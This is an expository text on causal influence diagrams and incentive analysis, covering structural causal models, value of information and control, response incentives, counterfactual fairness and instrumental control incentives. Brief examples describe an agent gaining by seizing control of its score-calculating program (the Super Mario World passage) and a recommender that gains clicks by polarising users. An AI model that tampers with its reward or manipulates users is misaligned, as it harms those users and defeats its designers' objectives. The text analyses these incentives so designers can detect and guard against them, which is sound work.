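When knowing or controlling a variable has a high value, an analyst may also look for options that the original diagram left out. Shachter describes a traveller who must choose a holiday activity before knowing the weather. Choosing a resort with many activities could be as good as hiring a clairvoyant, because the traveller could decide each morning. The party host could get the same benefit by keeping both locations available until tomorrow, which would be worth up to 20. A tent that made an outdoor party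 as good in rain as in sun would be worth 50, as much as control of the weather.

The host would pay up to 50 for sun, but neither location affects the weather, so this high value of control may not affect what the host does until somebody adds an option that does. For this reason, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) treats the value of control as a guide to what an agent would like to control, which can include variables that none of its available choices can influence.

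## Pearl's causal models and how influence diagrams became causal

The two graphs of the fuel gauge fitted the same probabilities but implied different effects of tampering. Judea Pearl's causal models settle such questions by giving each variable a function instead of a table of probabilities.

A *structural causal model* (SCM) consists of a set of variables, a random background term for each variable, a function for each variable, and a probability distribution over the background terms. The function computes the variable from its direct causes and its background term:

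$$x = f_X(\mathrm{pa}_X, \varepsilon_X)$$

The background terms stand for everything the modeller has left out, and all the randomness in the model comes from them. In the version Everitt and colleagues use for incentive analysis, these terms are independent of one another. The functions cannot form a loop, so anyone who knew the values of all the background terms could work out every other variable in turn.

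In the gauge example, the tank's background term makes the tank full or empty with equal probability. The gauge's background term is "working" with probability 0.9 and "faulty" with probability 0.1. A working gauge shows the tank's true state, and a faulty one shows the opposite. The mission succeeds if the tank is full.

### Interventions

An *intervention*, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged. The tank's function does not take the gauge as an input, so do(Gauge = full) leaves the probability of a full tank at 0.5.

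In *Causation and Decision Theory* (2021), Pearl argues that expected utility should use the probabilities that result from an intervention:

$$EU(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid do(X = x))\,U(y)$$

Using the ordinary conditional probability $P(y \mid x)$ would lead to bad decisions. Patients would avoid the doctor because people who see doctors are more likely to be seriously ill. People worried about a storm would tamper with the barometer. Pearl considers the philosophical debate about which probability belongs in the formula settled, though people who would take only one box in Newcomb's problem may disagree.

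A *soft intervention* replaces a variable's function with another function of the same inputs, and the new function need not be constant. A mechanic who repairs the gauge so that it always matches the tank makes a soft intervention. The wizard who controlled the party host's rain detector would make an ordinary intervention by having it always indicate sun, and a soft one by making it always right or always wrong.

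### What would have happened

Counterfactual questions are about a particular case in which something has already happened. Suppose a driver sets out with the fuel gauge at full and runs out of fuel because the tank was empty. One counterfactual question is whether the gauge would have pointed to full if the tank had been full.

We can answer this with an SCM in three steps. We first use the evidence to work out the background terms, and find that the gauge was faulty. We then replace the tank's function with the constant "full". Finally, we recompute the gauge with its background term held fixed. A faulty gauge shows the opposite of the truth, so it would have pointed to empty. Without the evidence from this trip, we would have said that filling the tank gives a 90% chance that the gauge reads full.

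The answer depends on how the gauge fails, which the probabilities alone do not determine. Suppose instead that the gauge works with probability 0.8, is stuck at full with probability 0.1 and is stuck at empty with probability 0.1. It is still right 90% of the time, whether the tank is full or empty. But now the driver's gauge must have been stuck at full, so it would also have pointed to full if the tank had been full.

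In *What Is a Causal Graph?*, Philip Dawid (2024) raises this as a general objection to relying on the functions in an SCM. The two gauge models make the same predictions for every observation and every experiment on the tank, the gauge and the mission. Nobody can observe what the same gauge would show at the same moment both with a full tank and with an empty one, so no such data can favour one model over the other. Dawid recommends reporting the range of answers that the data allow, which for this driver is the full range from 0 to 1. An engineer who knew how such gauges break could narrow it, but that knowledge would have to come from outside the model's variables.

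The objection is weaker against claims that a graph admits an incentive. Such a claim requires only that some model with that graph has the incentive, so the modeller does not have to choose one set of functions.

### Following one route at a time

A recommender's posts can change a user's opinion, which can change how many posts the user clicks. Suppose at first that these are the only causal effects, so the graph is Posts → Opinion → Clicks. Half of users are impressionable and form strong opinions if they see political posts. Nobody forms strong opinions from neutral posts. Users with strong opinions click five times, and the rest click twice. The average is therefore 2 clicks per user with neutral posts and 3.5 with political ones.

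If political posts also attract one extra click from everyone, the diagram needs a direct arrow from Posts to Clicks, and the average with political posts rises to 4.5 clicks. How much of the gain of 2.5 comes from changing opinions?

To find out, we keep the neutral posts but give each user the opinion they *would* have had after seeing political ones. This is a *nested counterfactual*, in which the value we set in one hypothetical situation comes from another. With $U$ for clicks, $O$ for opinion and $d$ for the hypothetical posts, Everitt and colleagues write it as

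$$U_{O_d}(\varepsilon) = U_o(\varepsilon), \quad \text{where } o = O_d(\varepsilon)$$

The background terms $\varepsilon$ are the same throughout, so an impressionable user stays impressionable. The average is 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 clicks. Changed opinions therefore account for 1.5 of the extra clicks, and the direct appeal of political posts accounts for the remaining 1. Everitt and colleagues need this separation to say whether an agent can gain through a particular variable.

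### Causes relative to decisions

Decision analysts were slow to adopt causal language, which Shachter and Heckerman recall had long been "taboo" in their field. In *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (1994), Heckerman and Shachter attributed this largely to the lack of a precise definition of causality. They asked what people use the notion for, rather than what it is, and derived a definition from decisions.

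They started with the idea of a variable that no choice could change, which they later called *unresponsive*. Let $S$ be the state of the world, described so fully that it determines what would follow from each possible choice. Let $X[S, d]$ be the value that $X$ would take in that state if the decision maker chose $d$. Then $X$ is unresponsive to the decision if

$$X[S, d_1] = X[S, d_2]$$

for every possible state and every pair of choices.

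Being unresponsive is a stronger property than being independent. Suppose someone bets on a fair coin. The probability of winning is one half whether they choose heads or tails, so winning is independent of the choice. But if the coin lands heads, a bet on heads wins and a bet on tails loses, so winning is responsive to the choice. An ordinary influence diagram could omit the arrow from the choice to winning and still have the right probabilities.

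Heckerman and Shachter define causes among chance variables by considering what happens when a choice leaves some other variable unchanged. Suppose a doctor decides whether to recommend a drug, the patient decides whether to take it, and the patient may recover. If the recommendation can affect recovery only by changing whether the patient takes the drug, then taking the drug is a cause of recovery with respect to the recommendation. In general, the causes of a variable are a minimal set of other variables such that no choice can change the variable without changing something in the set.

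A cause is therefore relative to the decisions under consideration. The patient's genes may affect recovery, but they are not a cause of it with respect to the doctor's recommendation, which cannot change them. They could become a cause if we added a decision about gene therapy. We only need to imagine the decision, even if it is not feasible. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* gives an example where two decisions about the same variable lead to different conclusions. Someone might believe that a person's sex is a cause of breast cancer with respect to changing chromosomes at conception, but not with respect to surgery at birth.

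The definition also gives a test for whether an action is an intervention in Pearl's sense. Heckerman and Shachter require that the action affect other variables only through its target, and they define this requirement using unresponsiveness. Making someone wealthy by giving them stolen money and telling them where it came from would usually fail this test, because most people would be unhappy about the theft as well as affected by the wealth. Pearl took interventions as a starting point, but one needs some causal knowledge to recognise them.

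Heckerman and Shachter, in *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (1995), saw a practical advantage in this relativity. Pearl's models require a causal explanation for every dependence among the variables, but a doctor who cannot change a patient's genes only needs to know what they indicate about the drug's likely effect, without having to explain why.

### Mapping variables and canonical form

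A *mapping variable* represents how one variable would respond to each possible value of others. Whether a patient takes the drug could depend on the doctor's recommendation in four ways:

| Type of patient | Doctor recommends the drug | Doctor advises against it |
|---|---|---|
| Complier | Takes it | Does not take it |
| Defier | Does not take it | Takes it |
| Always taker | Takes it | Takes it |
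| Never taker | Does not take it | Does not take it |

The patient's type and the recommendation together determine whether the patient takes the drug. The doctor is uncertain about the type, but the recommendation cannot change it. A second mapping variable describes whether the drug would help the patient, hurt them or make no difference.

Howard's canonical form already used mapping variables for responses to decisions, and Heckerman and Shachter extended them to responses to chance variables. Every variable that responds to a decision is then a function of its causes and a mapping variable, and all the uncertainty is in nodes that the decisions cannot affect.

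These functions are Pearl's structural equations, with mapping variables as the background terms. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* proves this equivalence for a diagram that includes a decision about whether to intervene on each chance variable, and in which each variable's causes are its parents and its own intervention decision. If the diagram has fewer decisions, only the variables downstream of them need functions. In the medical example, the patient's genes are not downstream of a decision, so they can have an ordinary probability distribution and an arrow to the patient's type.

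Mapping variables also show why the two models of the gauge could not be distinguished from data. A reading can depend on the tank in four ways. It can match the tank, show the opposite, stay at full or stay at empty. The first model gives these four ways probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the second gives them 0.8, 0, 0.1 and 0.1. Specifying such a distribution takes three numbers, since the fourth follows from the others. But records and experiments provide only two, the probability that the gauge reads full when the tank is full and the probability that it reads full when the tank is empty.

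If a variable has $r$ values and its causes have $q$ combinations of values, there are $r^q$ possible mappings, so the number grows quickly in larger problems. Canonical form can keep the number down by leaving out responses to variables that no decision affects. For a version of the medical problem that included genes, Heckerman and Shachter needed 13 probabilities, compared with 31 for Pearl's model with independent background terms.

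Canonical form also supports counterfactuals. Suppose the doctor recommended the drug, the patient took it and the patient recovered. To work out what would have happened without the recommendation, the analyst draws a second copy of the nodes for the recommendation, drug use and recovery. Both copies share the genes and mapping variables, so what happened in the first is evidence about the second.

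### Decisions about whether to intervene

Dawid combined functions and decisions in a 2002 paper on influence diagrams for causal modelling. In what he called a "functional influence diagram", every node except a decision has a function. Everitt and colleagues trace their own models to this diagram, which they rename a structural causal influence model (SCIM). But Dawid prefers to do without functions where possible. For most causal questions, he adds a *regime indicator*, a node that shows whether someone has intervened on a variable.

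The indicator for Gauge, $F_G$, shows how the gauge's reading came about. It has three possible values: full, empty and idle. The first two mean that somebody has set the needle, and "idle" means that the gauge is working as usual. Like a decision node, $F_G$ has no probability distribution.

Adding the indicator distinguishes the two graphs of the gauge, which otherwise imply the same independences:

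$$F_G \to \text{Gauge} \leftarrow \text{Tank} \to \text{Mission}$$

$$F_G \to \text{Gauge} \to \text{Tank} \to \text{Mission}$$

In the first graph, Gauge is a collider, so d-separation shows that setting the needle makes no difference to the tank. In the second, the path from $F_G$ to Tank is open. The assumption about tampering is now explicit in the graph, and analysts can identify it with the same test they use for probabilities.

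One indicator does not give every arrow a causal meaning. In the first graph, we could still reverse the arrow from Tank to Mission without changing any of the independences, including those that involve $F_G$. If every variable has its own indicator, no arrow can be reversed in this way. Each variable's probabilities given its parents must then be the same whether the parents took their values naturally or somebody set them. Dawid warns that these assumptions are very strong, and that modellers should defend them for the case at hand instead of adding indicators by default.

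Dawid (2014) considers this approach simpler than those based on functions because it needs only a small extension of ordinary statistics. The approach gives the same answers as an SCM about the effects of interventions. Only counterfactual questions about particular cases require the functions, and data may not determine the answers to those questions.

### Doing, controlling and finding out

Shachter and Heckerman compare the values of do and control with the *value of revelation*, which is how much better off the decision maker would be after learning that a variable had taken its most desirable value. Howard suggested this measure because interventions can be cumbersome or implausible to imagine, whereas revelation only requires the decision maker to imagine receiving good news.

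Getting good news from a variable's value may be quite different from being able to set that value. Shachter and Heckerman illustrate this with income tax. Suppose a worker has a 0.9 probability of earning $100,000 and paying $30,000 of it in tax. Otherwise, they will lose their job, earn nothing and pay no tax. Their expected income after tax is 0.9 × $70,000 = $63,000.

If the worker could choose to pay no tax, their expected after-tax income would rise from $63,000 to $90,000, so the value of do is $27,000. But *learning* that the tax bill will be zero would be bad news, because it would mean that the worker was going to lose their job. The best news would be a bill for $30,000, which would guarantee $70,000 after tax, so the value of revelation is $7,000.

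In this example, control means choosing how the tax depends on income. The value of control is also $27,000, because paying nothing is best at either income. The value of control is never less than the value of do, since one way to control a variable is to fix it. It is greater if the best setting depends on the variable's causes, as with the sales forecast. Both values assume that the intervention affects other variables only through its target, unlike the wish in "The Monkey's Paw".

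Shachter and Heckerman prove that all three values coincide if the variable has no parents. In the original party problem, nothing in the diagram causes the weather, so guaranteeing sun and learning that it will be sunny are each worth 50 to the host. The values also coincide if the variable d-separates its parents from the utility. For example, exposure to a disease may affect health only by causing infection. Once we know whether someone is infected, knowing whether they were exposed doesn't help us predict their health. So learning that they are not infected is as good as preventing the infection, and making infection depend on exposure has no benefit. Income tax fails this condition because income also affects what the worker has left other than through the tax.

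### How causal must a diagram be?

Heckerman and Shachter's 1994 paper used the name "causal influence diagram" in a weaker sense than recent work on incentives does. They required only that no decision can change a variable once its parents are fixed. The arrows therefore have to represent the effects of decisions correctly, but arrows between variables that no decision affects can point either way. Everitt and colleagues require every arrow except the information links to represent direct causal influence.

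They defend the stronger condition with two pairs of diagrams. In one pair, the diagrams differ only in the direction of an arrow between two variables that the decision does not affect. The same problem arises if we add air pressure to the party example. Suppose high pressure always brings sun, low pressure always brings rain, and the host can see tomorrow's weather before choosing a location. The correct diagram has an arrow from Pressure to Weather, and the alternative reverses it.

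Both diagrams give the same probabilities under every policy. Both satisfy the weaker condition, because the choice of location changes neither the pressure nor the weather. In both, the best policy is to go outdoors if the weather will be sunny, and its expected utility is 70.

The two diagrams give different predictions about what would happen if somebody changed the pressure. In the correct diagram, forcing the pressure down would bring rain, and the host would move the party indoors. Forcing it up would guarantee sun and raise the expected utility to 100, so controlling the pressure is worth 30. In the alternative diagram, changing the pressure would affect neither the weather nor the host, so controlling it would be worth nothing. An analyst who used that diagram would conclude that an optimal host has no reason to respond to changes in pressure.

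The other pair shows that a diagram can also be wrong downstream of a decision. Suppose a recommender's posts completely determined a user's opinion, and the opinion then affected clicks. A diagram could omit the arrow from Opinion to Clicks and draw one from Posts to Clicks instead. It would predict the right number of clicks under every policy, but it would not show that the recommender gets those clicks by changing opinions.

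If we imagine a decision that could change the air pressure, the weather responds to it, so the alternative diagram no longer meets even Heckerman and Shachter's condition. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that adding such a decision for every variable would make a weakly causal diagram fully causal. The disagreement is therefore largely about which decisions the diagram has to allow for. An adviser can consider only the client's real options, but an incentive analyst also asks how an agent would respond to changes it could never make itself.

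Everitt and colleagues note that their results on the value of information hold even for diagrams that are not causal, because observing a variable does not change its mechanism. For the other incentives, the analyst has to justify the direction of arrows that an adviser could ignore. Records of pressure and weather would fit both party diagrams equally well, so the analyst would need an experiment or knowledge of meteorology to determine the direction of the arrow between them.

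## Which facts an optimal agent will respond to

Everitt and colleagues use a hypothetical university to show how a graph can reveal which facts an optimal predictor would use. The university wants to predict applicants' grades without treating people differently because of their race or gender. In their example, race affects which high school an applicant attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and that education affects their grade. Gender affects none of these. The predictor sees each applicant's school and gender, but not their race.

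The diagram for this problem contains the path

$$\text{Race} \to \text{High school} \to \text{Education} \to \text{Grade} \to \text{Accuracy} \leftarrow \text{Prediction}$$

and information links from High school and Gender to Prediction. Prediction is the decision node, Accuracy is the utility node, and the others are chance nodes.

### From a diagram to a causal model

This is a *causal influence diagram* (CID), so every arrow except the information links represents direct causal influence. Utility nodes in a CID have no children. A *structural causal influence model* (SCIM) adds to the diagram a function for every node except the decision and a probability distribution for the background terms. Each variable has a finite number of possible values.

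The decision node has a background term but no function until the agent chooses a policy:

$$d = \pi(\mathrm{pa}_D, \varepsilon_D)$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}_D$ is what the agent observes, and the background term $\varepsilon_D$ lets it randomise. Adding a policy gives every node a function, so the SCIM becomes an ordinary SCM. We can then intervene on any variable and work out how the agent's decision would change. Howard's canonical form would not be enough for this, because race is not downstream of a decision.

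Suppose that half of the applicants in the example belong to group A and half to group B. Half of all applicants would attend Northside if they belonged to group A and Southside if they belonged to group B. A quarter would attend Northside either way, and a quarter would attend Southside either way. So 75% of group A and 25% of group B attend Northside. At Northside, 80% of applicants get high grades, compared with 30% at Southside. The predictor answers "high" or "low" and scores 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. Its best policy is to answer "high" for Northside and "low" for Southside, which gives an expected score of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.75.

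### Which observations can be worth having

An observation is *material* if removing its information link would lower the best attainable expected utility. The school is material in this model because, without it, the predictor's best policy would be to answer "high" for everyone, which is right 55% of the time. A variable that the agent does not observe has positive value of information if adding an information link from it to the decision would make it material.

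A graphical test can often show that an observation is not material, whatever the numbers are. Let $U^D$ be the utility nodes downstream of the decision $D$. An observation $X$ is *nonrequisite* if

$$X \perp U^D \mid (\mathrm{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\}$$

In words, the decision and the agent's other observations d-separate $X$ from every utility that the decision can affect. Otherwise $X$ is *requisite*.

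Gender is nonrequisite because conditioning blocks its paths to Accuracy. One path goes through Prediction, and conditioning on Prediction blocks it. Another goes from Gender to Prediction, back along the information link to High school, and on through Education. Prediction is a collider on this path, so conditioning on it does not block the path, but conditioning on High school does. High school is requisite because nothing in the conditioning set blocks its path to Accuracy through Education and Grade.

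A test of this kind is *sound* if no model with the graph has an incentive that the test rules out. It is *complete* if the graph admits every incentive that the test does not rule out, meaning that at least one model with the graph has that incentive. Everitt and colleagues proved that the test for requisite observations is both. For any $X$ that is not downstream of the decision, a CID with one decision admits positive value of information for $X$ if and only if $X$ is requisite once we add a link from $X$ to the decision.

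A requisite observation can have no value in a particular model, even though the graphical criterion is complete. If 60% of Southside's applicants got high grades, the best answer would be "high" for both schools, so the school would be informative but not material, like the rain detector that was right 60% of the time. The graph would be the same, so no test that uses only the graph could distinguish this model from the original.

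### Why completeness is harder to prove

Soundness follows from d-separation. Given the decision and the requisite observations, the nonrequisite observations carry no information about the utility. We can therefore change any optimal policy so that the agent acts as if each nonrequisite observation always had the same fixed value, and the new policy will do just as well.

This argument drops all the nonrequisite observations at once. Everitt and colleagues show that this is valid, because observations that are each nonrequisite are also jointly d-separated from the utility. The result does not extend to every observation an agent could do without individually. For example, an agent with two identical thermometers can do without either one but not both. The graphical test classifies both as requisite because each is still d-connected to the temperature given the other.

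Completeness requires more than d-separation. A connection in the graph allows the utility to depend on $X$, but learning $X$ can change how well an agent expects to do without changing what it should do. If the party host learns that the guests are in a good mood, for example, both locations may become more attractive by the same amount. According to Everitt and colleagues, Nielsen and Jensen's attempted proof in 1999 failed because it overlooked this possibility.

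The proof constructs a model in which the agent does worse without the observation. The most interesting case is a path that passes through a collider. Suppose that $W$ and $S$ are independent and each equals 1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent observes $W$ and the product $O = W \times S$, but not $S$. Its utility is $D \times S$, where $D$ is its decision, so it wants to choose the same value as $S$. An agent that sees both $W$ and $O$ can multiply them to recover $S$, for a utility of 1. An agent that sees only $O$ learns nothing about $S$, and its expected utility is 0. Although $W$ is independent of $S$, it is material because the agent needs it to interpret $O$. For a path with several colliders, the proof uses a chain of such products.

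### Response incentives

The predictor is not given an applicant's race, but changing the race could still change the prediction. For example, an applicant from group A may attend Northside but would have attended Southside if they had belonged to group B. The best policy predicts a high grade for this applicant but would have predicted a low one if their race had been different.

A policy *responds* to $X$ if some intervention on $X$ would change the decision for at least one setting of the background terms. There is a *response incentive* on $X$ if this is true of every optimal policy:

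$$\text{for every optimal } \pi, \text{ there are } x \text{ and } \varepsilon \text{ such that } D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$$

In our model there is a response incentive on race. But race has no value of information, because a predictor that already knows the school would learn nothing more about the grade from it. The quality of the applicant's education does have value of information, since knowing it could improve the predictions. There is no response incentive on it, however, because the predictor cannot observe it or any of its effects, so changing it would not affect the predictions.

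The *minimal reduction* of a CID is the graph that remains after removing every information link from a nonrequisite observation. Everitt and colleagues proved that a CID with one decision admits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to the decision. In the grade example, the reduction removes the link from Gender but keeps the path from Race through High school. The reduction also makes the problem easier to solve. With two genders and two schools, there are 16 deterministic policies, but an analyst needs to compare only the four that ignore gender.

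Soundness again follows from the existence of an optimal policy that uses only requisite observations. If no path from $X$ to the decision remains, changing $X$ cannot affect what that policy does. The completeness proof adapts the model with the coded message. In the typical case, $X$ is always 1 unless somebody intervenes, and the agent observes $X$ times the key instead of the key. Setting $X$ to 0 hides the key from the agent, so no optimal policy can keep making the same decisions. Every optimal policy therefore responds to $X$, even though observing $X$ would be worthless because it never varies on its own.

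*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, a 2020 preprint by Carey, Langlois and colleagues, introduced response incentives as a correction to earlier work. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues had defined an "observation incentive" as positive value of information, which includes facts that cannot shape behaviour. For example, a pilot whose altitude sensors were irreparably broken would still gain from knowing the plane's altitude, but could not respond to it.

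The preprint's main example is a lecturer who must decide whether to put a lecture online and cares about test results. The lecturer knows how many graduate students are in the class, and this number affects attendance, so the graph admits a response incentive on it. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer cannot know about it in advance, so it cannot have a response incentive. The reviews of a recent paper cannot have one either, because although the lecturer knows them, they have no bearing on the test.

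### Incentives to be unfair

Whether a response incentive is welcome depends on the variable. Designers might want a system to respond to its shutdown button, but not to an applicant's race. In 2017 Kusner and colleagues proposed *counterfactual fairness* as a standard for such cases. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to a sensitive attribute $A$ if

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(D_{a'} = d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D, a) = \Pr\nolimits_\pi(D = d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D, a)$$

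for every decision $d$, every alternative value $a'$, and every combination of observations and actual attribute $a$ that can occur. The best grade predictor fails this test. It always predicts high grades for applicants from group A who attend Northside. Two thirds of them would have attended Southside if they had belonged to group B, so the probability of a high prediction would have fallen from 1 to one third.

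Everitt and colleagues proved that *all* optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if there is a response incentive on it. Under an earlier graphical condition from Kusner and colleagues, unfairness is possible only if the attribute is an ancestor of the decision, as both race and gender are. The response incentive criterion shows that the predictor might need to be unfair with respect to race to be optimal, but never with respect to gender.

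A real predictor may still respond to gender. If exactly half of a school's applicants got high grades, an optimal policy could predict "high" for its women and "low" for its men without losing accuracy. A predictor trained on limited data could also pick up a chance correlation between gender and grades.

The university can remove the response incentive on race by withholding the school from the predictor. In our model, this reduces accuracy from 75% to 55%. The graph does not show the size of this loss, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help compare the strengths of incentives.

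Withholding the school also gives value of information to race, which had none before. A predictor that knew only the applicant's race would answer "high" for group A and "low" for group B and be right 62.5% of the time. Suppose the university later adds postcodes as an input, and race affects where people live. The postcode is then evidence about the school, so it is requisite, and the graph again admits a response incentive on race. Everitt and colleagues suggest checking sensitive attributes for value of information to catch such unanticipated correlations early.

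The following table shows what the graph admits with and without the school as an input.

| Variable | Value of information, with school | Response incentive, with school | Value of information, without school | Response incentive, without school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gender | No | No | No | No |
| High school | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Education | Yes | No | Yes | No |

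### Several decisions

The single-decision theorems cover supervised learning and problems in which an agent chooses a whole policy at once. When an agent makes a series of decisions, the analyst has to consider how an observation at one decision might affect the others.

*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extended the result on value of information to many such problems. A diagram is *soluble* if its decisions can be ordered so that the agent can always choose an optimal rule for each one without knowing which rules it followed at the earlier ones. Every diagram with no-forgetting is soluble, and so is a Markov decision process in which the agent sees only the current state. The diagram of the shipyard whose two sales managers negotiate separately is not soluble.

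In a soluble diagram, removing one nonrequisite link can make another nonrequisite, so the analyst has to repeat the test. Suppose an agent makes two choices, and its payoff depends only on those choices. It sees a coin toss before the first choice. Before the second, it sees a record of the toss and remembers its first choice. The record is nonrequisite for the second choice, so we can remove the link between them. Before this removal, the toss seems requisite for the first choice, because it could affect the payoff through the record and the second choice. Afterward, the toss can affect the payoff only through the first choice, so we can remove the link from the toss to that choice too. The order of removal does not affect the final graph.

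Nilsson and Lauritzen showed in 2000 that this procedure is sound, and van Merwijk and colleagues proved that it is complete for observations of chance nodes. If the procedure keeps the link from a chance node, the observation has positive value in some model with that graph.

Their proof needs more elaborate models than the proof for one decision. For example, in a game with a coin and two face-down cards, the agent sees the coin, turns over one card, sees the coin again, and then names a card. We want a scoring rule that makes the first look at the coin valuable. Awarding a point for naming the left card after heads and the right card after tails would not work, because the agent could ignore the first look and use the second.

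The solution is to add a second point for correctly stating the colour of the named card, which is red or black with equal probability. To be sure of both points, the agent has to name the card that matches the coin and know its colour, so it has to turn over that card. Without the first look at the coin, it would turn over the wrong card half the time and then guess a colour, for an expected score of 1.75 instead of 2. With more decisions, the proof sets up a tree of such tasks, in which the agent has a reason at each later decision to pass on the information that an earlier one needs.

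Van Merwijk and colleagues applied the test to an AI system that receives a suggested action from a person at each step. Every link remains, which confirms that the suggestions can be valuable to the system as evidence about its reward. They also added the test to PyCID, an open-source program for analysing causal influence diagrams. They left response incentives in diagrams with several decisions to future work.

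Their theorem does not cover the value of remembering an earlier decision. In the example with two choices and a recorded coin toss, the first choice is requisite for the second because it affects the payoff directly. But the agent could plan the best pair of choices in advance, so remembering the first has no value.

In other problems, remembering a decision is essential. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives an example in which the first decision can carry information to the second. The agent sees a coin toss and makes its first decision. It later has to call the toss, but can remember only that decision. If it chose 1 for heads and 0 for tails, it can call the toss correctly every time. Without the memory, it would be right half the time. This problem is not soluble, because what the first decision reveals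 about the toss depends on the rule the agent used to make it.

Lee and Bareinboim proposed a more powerful test in 2020 that also applies to such problems. It can consider several observations and decisions together. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this is necessary because checking each observation separately can miss redundancies. For example, an optimal policy may be able to replace an observation with a constant, or with a value computed from the other observations, so that several decisions can do without it at once.

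Nobody has shown whether this test is complete. Carey, Lee and Evans proved that one of its conditions is necessary, in the sense that if no observation in a graph can meet that condition, every observation that passes the simpler single-decision checks can have value in some model. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) describes this result as a step towards a complete criterion. The remaining difficulty is to construct models in which the agent cannot get the same information by another route. In some graphs, two other decisions can encode a hidden fact, which the agent can recover by comparing them.

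## Which variables an optimal agent has reason to influence

The university's grade predictor is right 75% of the time. If it could send every applicant to Northside, where 80% get high grades, it could always answer "high" and be right 80% of the time. If it could set the grades, it would never be wrong. Control over which school applicants attend is therefore worth 0.05 to the predictor, and control over the grades is worth 0.25. But a prediction affects neither, so the university can't infer from these values what the predictor will do.

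### Value of control in a graph

Let $\mathcal{U}$ be the sum of the utility nodes, and let $g^X$ be a soft intervention on $X$. In a SCIM, the value of controlling $X$ is the difference

$$\max_{g^X} \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}_{g^X}] - \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}]$$

Everitt and colleagues proved that a CID with one decision admits positive value of control for $X$ if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to a utility node. In the grade diagram, Race, High school, Education and Grade all have such a path. Gender does not, because its only path to Accuracy starts with the information link that the reduction removes.

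To see why the path is necessary, suppose we replace the function that determines $X$. The graph stays the same, so the agent still has an optimal policy that ignores the nonrequisite observations. If the minimal reduction has no path from $X$ to a utility node, the new function cannot affect how well this policy does. The policy would have done equally well before the change, so the agent gains nothing by controlling $X$. For the converse, the proof constructs models in which $X$ either affects the utility directly or gives the agent better information.

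In a 2019 example from Everitt and colleagues, a system recommends how many calories a user should eat, based on a step count from a fitness tracker. The system would gain directly from controlling the user's physical activity, which affects fitness. It would also gain from better tracker firmware, but only because a more accurate step count leads to better recommendations. It would gain nothing from improving an estimate of walking distance based on the step count alone, because it already has the step count.

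### How the concept changed

The 2019 preprint used "intervention incentive" for positive value of control. Everitt and colleagues avoided "control incentive" because they wanted incentives to predict behaviour, and an agent can control only what lies downstream of its decisions. Their example was gravity, which we may wish were weaker but can do little about. The word "intervention" suggested a change from outside the model.

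Carey and colleagues argued in 2020 that the concept of an intervention incentive still overstated the incentives that shape an agent's policy. By its definition, a chess program always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if none of the program's moves could cause it. They introduced a narrower "control incentive", which the 2021 paper renamed.

| Year | The agent would gain if it could control the variable | The agent's own choice affects its utility through the variable |
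|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Intervention incentive | No separate term |
| 2020 | Intervention incentive | Control incentive |
| 2021 | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |

The broader concept is useful when the diagram might be missing an arrow. For example, a player can make the game *Super Mario World* run arbitrary code by entering the right sequence of moves. A diagram of the game as its designers understood it would have no path from the moves to the program that calculates the score. But it would still show that an agent rewarded for its score could gain from controlling that program, which is a reason to protect the program.

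### The decision's effect through one variable

The 2021 definition uses a nested counterfactual to isolate what the agent's choice does by way of $X$. Let $X_d$ be the value that $X$ would take if the agent chose $d$. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on $X$, given the observations $\mathrm{pa}_D$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} \mid \mathrm{pa}_D]$$

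for every optimal policy $\pi^*$. On the right, the agent follows its optimal policy and everything responds as usual. On the left, $X$ behaves as if the agent had chosen $d$, while the rest of the world responds to the choice it really made. The definition leaves it implicit that $d$ can be any alternative choice. The 2020 version stated this, and required only that each optimal policy have some possible observation and some alternative for which the two sides differ.

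In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the definition by imagining two copies of the agent's decision. One copy affects the world only through $X$, and the other affects it in every other way. The incentive is present if the first copy affects the agent's utility.

A CID with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through $X$. The path may end at $X$, so an agent can trivially have this incentive on its own utility. This criterion does not require finding the minimal reduction first, because a path that starts at the decision cannot return to it and so uses no information links.

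The soundness proof covers the two ways such a path can be missing. If no path leads from the decision to $X$, $X$ has the same value whatever the agent chooses, so replacing it with $X_d$ changes nothing. If no path leads from $X$ to a utility node, the replacement may change the value of $X$ but cannot change the utility. The two sides of the definition are therefore equal in both cases.

One simple model is enough to prove completeness. Every variable on the path is 0 or 1, each one after the decision copies the one before it, and all variables off the path are 0. The agent's utility then equals its decision, so the agent chooses 1 and gets a utility of 1. If $X$ instead took the value it would have had after a choice of 0, the agent would get a utility of 0.

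The party host has no instrumental control incentive on the weather, no matter how valuable controlling it would be. In the grade example, the only variable downstream of the prediction is its accuracy, so the predictor has no instrumental control incentive on anyone's school, education or grade.

### A recommender that gains by polarising its users

Suppose a recommender can show a politically moderate user either a neutral post or a polarising one, and its utility is 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise. The neutral post leaves the user moderate, and a moderate user clicks on it with probability 0.6. The polarising post makes the user polarised, and a polarised user clicks on it with probability 0.9. A user who saw the polarising post but stayed moderate would click on it with probability 0.4.

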